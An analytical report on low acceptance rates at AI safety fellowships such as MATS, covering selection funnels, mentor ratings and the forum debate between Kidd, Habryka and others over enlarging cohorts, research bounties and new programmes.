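# Low acceptance rates at AI safety fellowships and the debate over larger cohorts

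## How AI safety fellowships select people and how low their acceptance rates are

AI safety fellowships fund research by people who want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI but have not yet made a career of it. Most last between nine weeks and six months. Each fellow works on a project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually supervises alongside a full-time job. Fellowships have become the normal way for researchers to enter the field. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. Żurek, who works on the field's talent pipelines and is a former fellow, also reported that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

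MATS (currently short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is the best documented of these fellowships. It began in 2021 and runs from Berkeley and London. MATS is an independent nonprofit, and its co-director Ryan Kidd says it has supported 446 researchers. AI safety nonprofits generally seek philanthropic funding. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, an organisation that brings new people into the field, names Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as mainstream funders.

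For the ten-week round that ended on 4 December 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel. In its call for the twelve-week Winter 2027 round, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 for technical work. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and finish the project. Afterwards they can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. About 80% of applicants receive the extension, so getting into the fellowship is much harder than extending it.

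### How MATS chose its Summer 2026 fellows

Every MATS fellow joins a stream, a group supervised by one mentor or a team of mentors. Streams used to review their own applicants, but for Summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally before any stream saw them. MATS's *Summer 2026* page described that programme as its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) gives detailed numbers for that round. It is a set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026 and meant to help design the next round. It draws on MATS's internal application records, but it names no author and is not hosted on MATS's own website. It reads like an internal working document, so its simple counts are probably right, but its interpretations are less certain. One of the analyses, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives the counts below.

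| Step | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Went forward to streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In a light first screen, applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks. A large language model then removed the 212 who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

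Most eliminations happened at the second step, in which language models scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, by far the most popular, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The technical execution score was half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. A multiplier then adjusted the research score for relevance, counting experience close to the stream's subject in full, experience in an adjacent area at 85% and experience in a distant one at 60%. An excellent researcher from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum total score before any mentor read the application. Roughly the top 600 applicants on this track advanced, and 804 advanced across all tracks.

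In the third step, people applied to particular streams. Mentors tested or interviewed 519 of them and put 189 on their ranked lists. The 126 people near the top of the lists got offers, and the other 63 went on a waiting list.

Offer rates varied by track. Of the applicants who selected the empirical track, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. These groups overlap because applicants could select more than one track.

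Applying can take many hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 22 hours applying to the previous round, including 13 on separate applications to individual streams, without getting an offer. MATS estimated that the general form for Autumn 2026 took only one or two hours, and it kept the longer tests for applicants who got past that form.

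### The MATS acceptance rate since 2022

In Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, MATS accepted 33% of applicants and had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. In Summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage of the application, or about 7% of those who completed all the stages. The 5.7% rate for Summer 2026 is based on completed applications, so the comparable 2025 figure is 7%. By that measure, MATS became somewhat harder to get into.

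Another of the unsigned analyses, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, counts completed applications for the five rounds from 6.0 to 10.0, which run from Summer 2024 to Summer 2026:

| Round | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| 6.0 (Summer 2024) | 1,184 |
| 7.0 (Winter 2025) | 878 |
| 8.0 (Summer 2025) | 1,454 |
| 9.0 (Winter 2026) | 1,296 |
| 10.0 (Summer 2026) | 2,210 |

The last figure includes seven duplicates, so the funnel starts at 2,203. Summer rounds have drawn more people than the winter rounds that followed them, so summers are best compared with summers. Finished applications rose by about half between summer 2025 and summer 2026. The number admitted also rose, by perhaps a quarter, from roughly 100 people (7% of 1,454). The acceptance rate fell from about 7% to 5.7%, a modest drop given how fast the pool grew. For the winter round in between, yeedrag had heard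 a rate of 8%. This is hearsay, but it would mean about 100 places, which fits the size of the cohorts on either side.

The acceptance rate may have fallen even less than this comparison suggests. The 7% for Summer 2025 is based on people who completed every stage, when streams still handled their own applicants. In Summer 2026, people applied to streams only after passing the central review, so completing an application may have taken less work, and the newer count may include some people who would have given up under the older system.

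MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three. The first autumn cohort started on 28 September 2026, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building, and the Winter 2027 cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April. The selection analysis forecast an autumn applicant pool at least as large as the summer one. A third round adds places over the year but may not change the acceptance rate for any single round, because many of the same people can apply again. Autumn decisions were due by early August 2026 and winter applications closed on 6 September, so rejected applicants had about a month to reapply. Acceptance rates for single rounds therefore understate a persistent applicant's chance of eventually getting in.

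### Other programmes

Several smaller or newer fellowships accept a smaller share of applicants than MATS does. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week programme in London, says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. It grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and its staff had the impression that the standard of the last person admitted had barely changed, because places had kept pace with interest.

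The lowest well-sourced acceptance rate is for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the AI company Anthropic funds four months of safety research supervised by its staff. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) reported that 32 of 2,000 applicants entered the second cohort, which works out at 1.6%. A figure of "less than 1.3%" also circulates online, but with 32 places, a rate that low would require almost 2,500 applications. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025 but does not give the number of applicants.

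The Future Impact Group (FIG) was fairly open to beginners in 2023, but its acceptance rate later fell below 2%. SPAR, which Kairos runs, is much larger. It took about 300 people in one round in 2025, and Covarrubias expected around 500 for Fall 2026. SPAR is cheaper to expand because it is remote and part-time and pays no stipend.

| Programme | Round or date | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
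| MATS | Summer 2026 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| Pivotal | Third quarter of 2026 | about 25 | typically about 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows | Second cohort, 2025 | 32 | 1.6% |
| FIG | After 2023 | – | under 2% |
| SPAR | 2025 | about 300 | – |
| SPAR | Fall 2026 | about 500 expected | – |

These rates depend partly on who applies, so they cannot be used to rank the programmes by difficulty. A one-hour application attracts more casual applicants than a twenty-hour one, and a programme that requires specialised skills may deter most of the people it would have rejected.

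### Fixed places and fixed standards

A programme can fix the number of places and fill them with the highest-ranked applicants, or it can set a standard, often called the bar, and admit everyone who meets it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places and 150 of them could do good work. If the programme fills its places, it accepts 10% of applicants and turns away at least 50 capable people. The next year, 2,000 people apply, but none of the additional 1,000 are suitable. The acceptance rate halves to 5%, while the programme still turns away at least 50 capable people. A programme that accepted everyone who met a fixed standard, and could identify them reliably, would have taken 150 people in both years. Its acceptance rate would also have halved, from 15% to 7.5%, even though it rejected no capable applicants.

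Real programmes both fill a limited number of places and hold applicants to a standard. MATS planned for about 120 fellows in Summer 2026, and its waiting list of 63 people suggests that places ran out before acceptable candidates did, at least in some streams. Yet mentors also tested or interviewed 330 people and then left them off their ranked lists, which suggests that those people fell short of a standard or were a poor match for the project. The biggest cut came at the second step, when MATS dropped 1,187 people to bring the pool down to a size that streams had time to review. Perhaps few of them would have got much further, since the lowest-scoring of the 804 who remained almost never made a ranked list.

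Some programmes seem to leave places empty rather than lower their standard for admission. Żurek found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for governance and policy work, at least a few left places empty despite plenty of applications, and Żurek suggested that they may have had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements. She based her finding on her own research, which was unpublished when she wrote, so it is unknown how many programmes had empty places or how many places they left empty.

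If she is right, money for extra places would not help those programmes, because they cannot fill the ones they have. Places can also stay empty because they usually belong to a particular mentor with a particular project. A mentor who finds nobody suitable may leave a place open while another stream turns good people away. At SPAR, applicants were spread unevenly across projects. The day before its Fall 2026 deadline, Covarrubias reported that about 67 projects had fewer than 20 applications each.

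### What a low acceptance rate leaves open

An acceptance rate below 5% may be wasteful, but the rate depends as much on who applies as on whom the programme rejects. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a forum post by someone who has received multiple rejection letters, sorts rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training first, people who applied to the wrong track and long shots. Only the near misses are a straightforward loss to the programme that rejects them. Applicants in the wrong track may be a loss to the field if nobody redirects them. The post does not estimate the size of each group, which can't be inferred from an acceptance rate.

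The applicant pools also overlap. Yeedrag advised putting real effort into the MATS form because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers. If 1,000 people each applied to the same five programmes, and each programme admitted 50, every programme would report an acceptance rate of 5%, but a quarter of the applicants would find a place if nobody received two offers.

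Repeat applications can also make a programme's applicants look weaker than the full set of people trying to enter the field, because strong candidates stop applying once a programme accepts them, while weaker ones keep applying. This cannot fully describe the applicants at MATS, where some mentors have publicly remarked on how well qualified theirs are. But those mentors were describing the people who impressed them, so their remarks are little evidence about the other two thousand.

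How large cohorts should be depends on the share of applicants who could do useful work if admitted. For Summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 received offers. If 5% of applicants could do useful work, that is 110 people, and the offers could have covered them all. If 10% could, that is 220 people, and even perfect selection would have left out 94. At 20%, it would have left out 315. The acceptance rate is 5.7% in each case. The streams' lists give a rough indication of the actual share, since mentors ranked 189 people, or 8.6% of applicants. But mentors may add reserve candidates without much conviction, and the streams did not rank the 1,399 applicants who didn't get past the first two steps.

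## The arguments for larger cohorts, for a high bar and for other routes into the field

People who agree that fellowships turn away capable applicants still disagree about the remedy. Some want the field to grow as fast as it can. Others think growth has already lowered the quality of the people coming in, or has led some of them to do work that makes AI more dangerous. There are also proposals to leave fellowships roughly as they are and focus on other routes into the field that need fewer mentors or reach different people.

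### The case for rapid growth

Kidd's forum post *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) makes the fullest case for growth. Kidd envisions a field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. He argues that hiring researchers one at a time can't achieve this, and that the field most needs founders and training programmes because each can bring in or employ many others. He declares a conflict of interest as a founder himself, and admits that he has less evidence for his claims than he would like.

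His main figures are three annual growth rates. The last column shows what each would amount to if it held for three years.

| | Growth per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from mentors to MATS | 2.2 times | 10.6 times |
| Applications from fellows to MATS | 1.8 times | 5.8 times |
| Deployed research talent | 1.25 times | 2.0 times |

At these rates, the number of fellowship applications for each working researcher would triple in three years. The rates are uncertain, though. In an early copy of the post, mentor applications grew 1.5 times a year, or 3.4 times over three years rather than 10.6. The figure for fellows is also higher than the growth in completed applications, which was about 1.4 times a year between summer 2024 and summer 2026, or roughly 2.5 times over three years. Kidd may have counted unfinished applications or used a longer period. Applications are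 probably growing faster than the field, but perhaps not by much.

At its present growth rate of 25% a year, the field would be about six times larger in eight years. Reaching the low end of his target, 10 times, would take 33% a year, a modest acceleration, while the high end, 100 times, would take 78%.

One objection Kidd anticipates is that the field lacks enough good ideas to occupy so many people. He replies that several research agendas could absorb them, and that a shortage of ideas would be a reason to recruit more widely, since most smart people work on something else. Another objection is that fast growth dilutes a field, and Kidd says he doesn't really understand it. He argues that grantmakers and selective programmes can hold their standards however large the field around them grows, that forums can moderate more strictly, and that funders can slow growth as a last resort. He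 expects the total effect to be better even if the average researcher got worse.

The arithmetic supports him as long as newcomers do some good and don't harm anyone else's work. A hundred researchers who contribute 10 units each produce 1,000. Adding another hundred who contribute 4 units each would lower the average to 7 but raise the total to 1,400. An opponent of growth therefore has to show that newcomers make other people's work worse, that some of them do harm, or that the money would achieve more elsewhere.

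### The dispute over the quality of fellows

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied under Kidd's post that filtering people at scale makes the filter less reliable. He argued that some of the people a field attracts and then rejects stay around, believing they deserve its money and places, and learn to look like what the selectors want, which makes every test less informative. He compared this to a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and the owners of good cars stop selling.

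Kidd answered that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though it might come with time, and that the bar at MATS had risen with every round for four years. Habryka was astonished. He thought it obvious that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in order to grow. He wrote that by the end of a round, half the fellows couldn't really say why AI might threaten humanity's survival. They might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but he considered them worse contributors to the field.

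Kidd cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test. He also mentioned the fall in the acceptance rate since 2022, but this is weak evidence for his case because Habryka's theory predicts the same trend. If a prestigious programme attracts people who are good at getting into things, applications rise and the acceptance rate falls. Kidd said he hadn't meant the rate as proof on its own.

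Habryka guessed that the mentor ratings had gone up because more of the mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he saw it as a strength. He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to care mainly about research ability and to think that people can learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but was very pessimistic about recruiting those who don't already seem to care deeply about existential risk.

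The two men therefore agree that fellows have become stronger technically and that a smaller share of them are drawn to theory and strategy. They disagree about which kind of person the field needs more, which can't be determined from coding scores.

The claim about half the fellows is easier to check, and it looks exaggerated. Kidd said that, in his experience, it was incorrect. A commenter who had been a fellow in both 4.0 (Summer 2023) and 8.0 (Summer 2025) found some truth in it, having met people in 8.0 who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but said that most of the cohort was very concerned. In an informal poll, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered the latest book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI.

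This former fellow guessed that quality had slipped slightly between the two rounds, and remembered Cohort 4.0 as having more deeply impressive people and also more very incompetent ones. If that is accurate, Kidd and Habryka could both be right, because Kidd was talking about the lowest standard MATS accepts and Habryka about the typical fellow. Whether losing both the weakest and the most exceptional members is a good trade depends on how much of a cohort's eventual value comes from a handful of people. One person's recollection of two cohorts is weak evidence, though, and friends made two years earlier may look better in hindsight.

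Another commenter suggested that the mix would change because the first rounds could draw on a backlog of people who had followed AI safety for years and wanted to spend a structured summer on it. Once those people had been through the programme, later rounds had to recruit from elsewhere. If so, cutting the cohort back to its old size wouldn't restore the old mix.

A high bar in Habryka's sense would thus require different admission criteria as well as fewer places. The former fellow proposed a short test without internet access, with questions such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. Others objected that such questions are easy to prepare for, and that people can build good research tools without believing in the danger from AI. The reply was that an early-career programme has no control over what its alumni do later, so selecting for motivation is its best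 way to influence what they do.

### Fast growth and easy problems

A commenter on Kidd's post applied the idea of "Eternal September" to AI safety. The phrase is old internet slang for newcomers arriving faster than a community can teach them its ways. New students used to flood Usenet, an early discussion network, each September and settle in after a few weeks. In 1993 commercial providers opened Usenet to the public, and newcomers began arriving all year. The commenter argued that if a field grows slowly enough, each intake absorbs its knowledge and strategic thinking and can pass them on to the next, but if it grows too fast, newcomers learn mostly from other newcomers.

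The commenter also disputed Kidd's claim that later stages can simply filter harder, arguing that filtering takes money and skilled people's time, and that a more aggressive filter misses more good candidates. The commenter added that local groups and introductory courses would suffer even if MATS kept its standards, because people learn from their peers before they reach a selective programme.

How serious this is depends on how fast the field grows. If nobody leaves, a field that grows to 1.25 times its size each year always has 20% of its people in their first year. At 1.33 times, which would meet the bottom of Kidd's target, the share is 25%. At 1.78 times, which amounts to growing a hundredfold in eight years, it is 44%. The worry is therefore a weak objection to moderately larger cohorts but a strong one to hundredfold growth. One field-builder in the thread accepted this drawback and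 favoured massive growth anyway, pointing out that banks and trading firms cope with crowds of applicants who game their criteria. They also noted that a trading firm soon finds out whether it hired well, while people in AI safety often get poor feedback on whether research helped.

Poor feedback also underlies the charge that growth favours easy problems. A commenter named Jeremy argued that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem, because they drift towards an easier one that turns out to be useless. He accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, and that a selection committee with experts in their field had informed the decision. Jeremy confirmed that he had meant those two and said he didn't know the details. He called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation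 he had come across, but still argued that deferring to a committee doesn't excuse choosing the wrong research.

His accusation was weak on the facts, but a MATS mentor in the same thread had a related complaint, that a large majority of the projects at a recent round's final poster session looked fairly shallow. The mentor blamed career incentives, which reward a finished, presentable project more than three months of thinking, and had begun to select people who would be happy just to think. A larger cohort could make this worse, because it would need more projects that a beginner can finish in about ten weeks, and few of the hardest questions in the field are suitable for such projects.

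### Whether fellowships feed AI capabilities work

A fellowship that trains machine-learning researchers could end up training people who go on to do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. In that case, larger cohorts might do net harm.

Kidd had already answered this in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). The median fellow was then a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject, so he believed most would have gone into AI anyway. MATS also discouraged people who only wanted an AI career by paying much less than an industry internship and requiring background knowledge equivalent to an introductory course in AI safety. The person who attended two rounds remembers having to take such a course before MATS 4.0 but not before 8.0, so that requirement seems to have weakened.

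MATS is less likely to have done harm if its fellows would have entered AI anyway, but it also gets less credit if many of them would have gone into safety research without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a forum post that audits these programmes, notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and that the MATS alumni survey had no comparison group.

Kidd also judged that adding one median fellow to safety was worth adding 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, because he thought safety had more easy gains left and much capabilities work was pointless. A forum commenter later illustrated the idea with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 people to each side, the totals would become 10,500 and 1,500. The ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the alumni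 went into capabilities.

This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters, which is a very permissive standard. Starting from 10:1, any intake improves the ratio if fewer than ten people go into capabilities for each one who goes into safety. A programme that sent 900 people to capabilities and 100 to safety could improve the ratio to 9.9:1, but few people would fund it. If the danger depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, the additional capabilities researchers do harm that the ratio doesn't measure. The argument also assumes that safety work never speeds up capabilities. Another commenter disputed this, arguing that partial progress on alignment makes systems more useful and so easier to deploy.

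Adam Scholl, a researcher who helped recruit at the AIRCS workshops between 2018 and 2020, gave an example of recruitment going wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, used these workshops to interest computer scientists in AI risk. Scholl's most obvious success was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left saying they would work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there when Scholl wrote. He argued that a recruiter can change the course of someone's career after a brief acquaintance, but then has almost no control over where it goes. He still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

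Kidd replied that, by his estimate, only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier AI companies. In the same exchange he mistakenly wrote that 27% were at frontier labs, and Scholl said that in Kidd's position he would find this very alarming. Kidd then corrected the figure. Of the 80% of alumni who work on AI safety, 27% do so at for-profit companies of any kind, including small safety start-ups, which is about 22% of all alumni. The figure does not show how many alumni work on capabilities or at frontier companies.

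The 2% figure is less certain. In a separate discussion, someone writing on behalf of MATS said that, in its career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1. If 80% work on safety, about 10% work on capabilities. The two figures may be compatible, because Kidd's 2% covers only frontier companies, but the share of alumni working on capabilities would then be several times larger than his reply suggested.

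Some critics see safety jobs at AI companies as part of the problem. Habryka believes that the presence of safety researchers at frontier companies has pressured many people to understate the risks. Another commenter under Kidd's post asked why scarce charitable money should pay to recruit and train staff for extremely rich companies. Kidd concedes that the concern is valid but thinks this work does good on balance. Anyone who agrees with the critics has reason to discount a large part of what MATS counts as success, whatever the cohort size.

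### Research bounties

In late 2025 Boyd Kane, an incoming MATS fellow, believed that programmes were turning away people who met their bar, and did not want them to lower it. Every additional fellow takes up a mentor's time and usually a research manager's, so Kane proposed a different route, limited by money instead of the number of mentors and managers.

The proposal is a public website of open research questions. A researcher would post a question, an organisation would attach a cash reward, and anyone could submit a paper answering the question. Newcomers often hesitate to spend months on an idea that an insider might know to be a dead end, and a $10,000 reward from a serious organisation would suggest that the question is worth the time. A successful answer could also help its author get hired. Kane pointed to cybersecurity and open-source software, where companies already pay for solutions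 in this way and sometimes recruit the people who supply them.

Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, objected to bounties because checking the answers takes a lot of time and few questions are both important and precise enough. He expected an hour of his mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging bounties. Kane largely agreed. Bounties would save staff the work of arranging visas and housing, but they would probably increase the load on researchers, whose time was already the bottleneck.

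Kane had also suggested a prediction market. An organisation would bet that no paper on the question would reach a certain number of citations, and authors with a paper ready would bet that theirs would. This would spare the researcher from judging, but citations favour people with academic connections and take a year or so to build up. Kane wasn't convinced by it either. Language models could screen out weak submissions. He doubted that they could carry out a full review, but that judgement may already be out of date.

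Even if checking were free and perfect, a bounty would pay only after the work was done. One commenter who wanted to do alignment research said that with a grant of £40,000 a year, they could spend nine months on a project in the hope of an additional £20,000. They couldn't work unpaid for nine months for a probable £60,000, because they would be broke if they failed or a rival finished first. An investor could pay the salary in return for most of the prize, but anyone able to pick the right people for that could simply make grants. An earlier AI alignment prize seems to have had this problem. An observer who looked at its 16 awards could find no winner with a full-time project outside alignment, which suggests that the money mostly went to people who already had the time.

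Bounties could therefore suit precise technical questions and people with other income. They would be much less useful to a capable applicant who needs the salary and guidance a fellowship provides.

### New programmes for people who don't apply

Both the call for larger cohorts and the bounty proposal focus on people who already want to enter the field. TilmanR, a forum user who organised Pivotal's first fellowship, argued that many potential contributors never apply. Some can't relocate, work full-time or take the financial risk. Others think the existing programmes are meant for somebody else. TilmanR suggested narrower programmes for groups such as open-source developers, consultants, quantitative traders, historians and people outside the main research hubs.

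TilmanR acknowledged that nobody knows how many people the field loses in this way. Someone who already worries about AI may well apply to a general fellowship even if its advertising features a different profession. Established programmes also have a reputation that attracts applicants, which new ones lack. On the other hand, TilmanR had the impression that first cohorts attract people willing to take risks, and that this willingness is loosely associated with later success, but called for someone to test this with data from several fellowships. Another forum user, who had argued for a wider variety of fellowships, replied that variety is valuable but that this doesn't show that starting new programmes is a better use of effort than enlarging old ones.

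Moving some people between existing programmes would be cheaper. A participant in the bounty discussion had seen SPAR, which is meant to be open to beginners, admit people who already had several AI safety publications or had done several SPAR projects. Programmes could invite such people to mentor instead, which would free a place for a beginner and add a supervisor.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

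Much of the case for larger cohorts rests on how people just below the cut-off would perform. If they would do nearly as well as those just above it, a fixed number of places wastes talent. Habryka would also want to know whether they understand the risks and can judge which problems matter, so a study that measured only technical output wouldn't persuade him. If most of the impact comes from a few people, a slightly weaker median does little harm as long as a larger cohort is more likely to include them. The harm would be much greater if those people stayed away because the programme was crowded.

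Growth also requires enough good mentors to supervise the extra projects and enough jobs for fellows afterwards. The worry that fellowships feed capabilities work depends on where alumni work several years later and where they would have worked without the fellowship. The case for bounties depends on how much expert time it takes to check an answer compared with supervising a fellow, and the case for new programmes depends on how many capable people the existing ones never reach.

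## Whether applicants just below the cut-off would do well

Nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done as a fellow, so the evidence is indirect. MATS has data on how well its applications predict performance among the people it admits, and a few programmes have followed up applicants they narrowly turned away. The less accurately a programme predicts performance, the more alike applicants just above and just below its cut-off will be, and the less it would lose by admitting a few more.

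### How well applications predict mentor ratings

MATS mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, one of the unsigned analyses of MATS's records, estimates how much of the variation in fellows' average ratings is explained by their applications. The predictors were a coding score, education and technical background. For MATS 8.0 and 9.0, they also included reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and motivation.

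| Round | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% |

The written summary gives the figure as under 25%, which contradicts two of the table's three rows. The true figures may well be lower than those in the table, though, because a regression on so few people fits noise. With nine predictors and 60 people, random numbers would appear to explain about 15% of the variation. The 8% for 7.0, which had fewer predictors, is about what chance would produce.

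The coding test was a worse guide. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one on the test 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentor ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three rounds, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The rising coding scores that Kidd cited are therefore weak evidence that fellows were improving, at least among people already good enough to get in.

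### Why weak prediction among fellows doesn't make the ranking worthless

Mentors rate only the people MATS admitted, which causes a problem called range restriction. For example, height helps in basketball, but it poorly predicts who scores most in a professional league because almost everyone there is tall.

Suppose an application score had a correlation of 0.5 with performance across all applicants, and so explained 25% of the variation in performance. If both measures followed a bell curve and a programme admitted the top 6% by that score, the correlation among its fellows would fall to about 0.2. The score would then explain only about 5% of the variation among fellows, although it would be just as useful for choosing them from the applicants.

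Selecting on several qualities at once also distorts the results. Someone who gets in with a poor coding score usually has other strengths, so coding skill can look useless or even harmful among fellows when it helps in the wider applicant pool. This may be why fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for mission alignment in all three rounds.

The Summer 2026 figures fit this pattern. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares applicants whom at least one stream ranked with those whom no stream ranked. Across all 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, a ranked applicant had a higher central score than an unranked one 82% of the time. Among the 791 who reached the final stage, this fell to 68%. The 82% is partly circular, since most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could rank them, but 68% is clearly above the 50% expected by chance.

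The central score was much worse at predicting results on an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that set applicants a five-hour research-engineering task. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the central score and the task result among the 87 people who completed the task. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.17 and 0.26, and all 87 had already passed heavy selection. The stream rejected 80 of them after the task, but about 23 of those 80 appeared on another stream's list.

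Experienced researchers' judgements of newcomers are noisy too. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, the AI safety researcher LawrenceC recalls that OpenAI twice turned down their internship applications without an interview. LawrenceC also collected a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of how promising 60 junior researchers seemed at first and later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of 10, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one rating in seven moved by two points or more. The two strongest performers were initially judged "somewhat above average" and "below average".

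Applications therefore probably separate strong candidates from weak ones across the whole pool, but they are a poor way to rank people near the cut-off.

### Applicants with low scores whom mentors wanted

*How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 empirical-track applicants in the final stage into tenths to see how closely mentors' choices followed the central score. Its text claims that streams essentially never ranked people in the bottom several tenths, and recommends automatically rejecting roughly the bottom 30% to 40%.

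Its own table contradicts this. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of the people in each of the lowest four tenths, compared with 38% of those in the top tenth. Those four groups included 33 of the 130 people ranked, so rejecting the lowest 40% would have removed a quarter of the candidates mentors wanted. This weakens the assumption that the 1,187 people MATS had dropped at the previous step had little chance.

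MATS also advanced some applicants whose central scores hadn't qualified them for the final stage. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 5 of the 14 (36%) whom MATS advanced for very high coding scores. They also ranked 13 of the 118 (11%) whom a language model recommended to streams other than Nanda's, which ran its own selection. Among everyone in the final stage of the empirical track, the rate was 19%. MATS didn't pick these exceptions at random, so their success rates can't be applied to everyone below the cut-off. Still, central scores alone would have excluded at least 18 people whom mentors wanted.

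Many rejected applicants also come back. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 of the Summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. Streams ranked 86 of them (15.2%), compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Those 86 were nearly half of everyone ranked. A few may have been former fellows, but MATS had presumably rejected most of them at least once. Some will have improved since then, and people with little chance probably didn't reapply. Even so, applicants rejected in the past clearly include many people whom mentors are glad to have.

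All of this shows whom mentors choose, which is not the same as who does well afterwards.

### Mentor ratings across four cohorts

Mentor ratings might have fallen if MATS had been admitting steadily weaker people. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the average ratings for four rounds.

| Round | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
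| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The ratings did not decline across the four cohorts, and 9.0 had the best figures. This somewhat supports Kidd's side of the dispute over quality, although the rise was uneven. It is weak evidence about larger cohorts, because the four cohorts were similar in size. MATS had no ratings for the roughly 120 fellows of Summer 2026 when it compiled the figures in May 2026.

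The mentors who rated fellows also differed between cohorts, and one mentor may give an 8 to work that another would give a 6. Mentors choose their own fellows, so a change in what they look for could raise the ratings even if fellows' overall ability stayed the same. Comparing each stream's first and last choices would be more informative, since the same mentor would have rated both.

The ratings are also no use for testing Habryka's complaint that many fellows don't understand the strategic case for their work. Knowledge of AI safety is one of the four things mentors rate, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in all four. This looks like a halo effect, where mentors who are impressed by a fellow mark them up on everything.

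The ratings also don't agree much with other judgements of the same fellows. In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between the ratings and reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans was 0.23 in 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. If the ratings are this noisy, no application could predict them closely, even if it measured ability well.

### Whether admission changes careers

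An applicant just below the cut-off who would do well as a fellow might also do well without the fellowship. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application data predicted fairly well which fellows went on to publish, and that the most useful item in 8.0 and 9.0 was a score for their earlier publications. The samples were small, and the analysis tested its predictions on the same people it had used to make them. But if people who have published before tend to publish again, their later papers can't be credited entirely to the fellowship.

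The usual way to separate the effect of training from that of selection is to compare fellows with similar people who didn't get in. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* is a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, apparently by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety. Only two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began, and none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. LASR Labs, for example, advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Without a comparison group, that figure could reflect good training or good selection.

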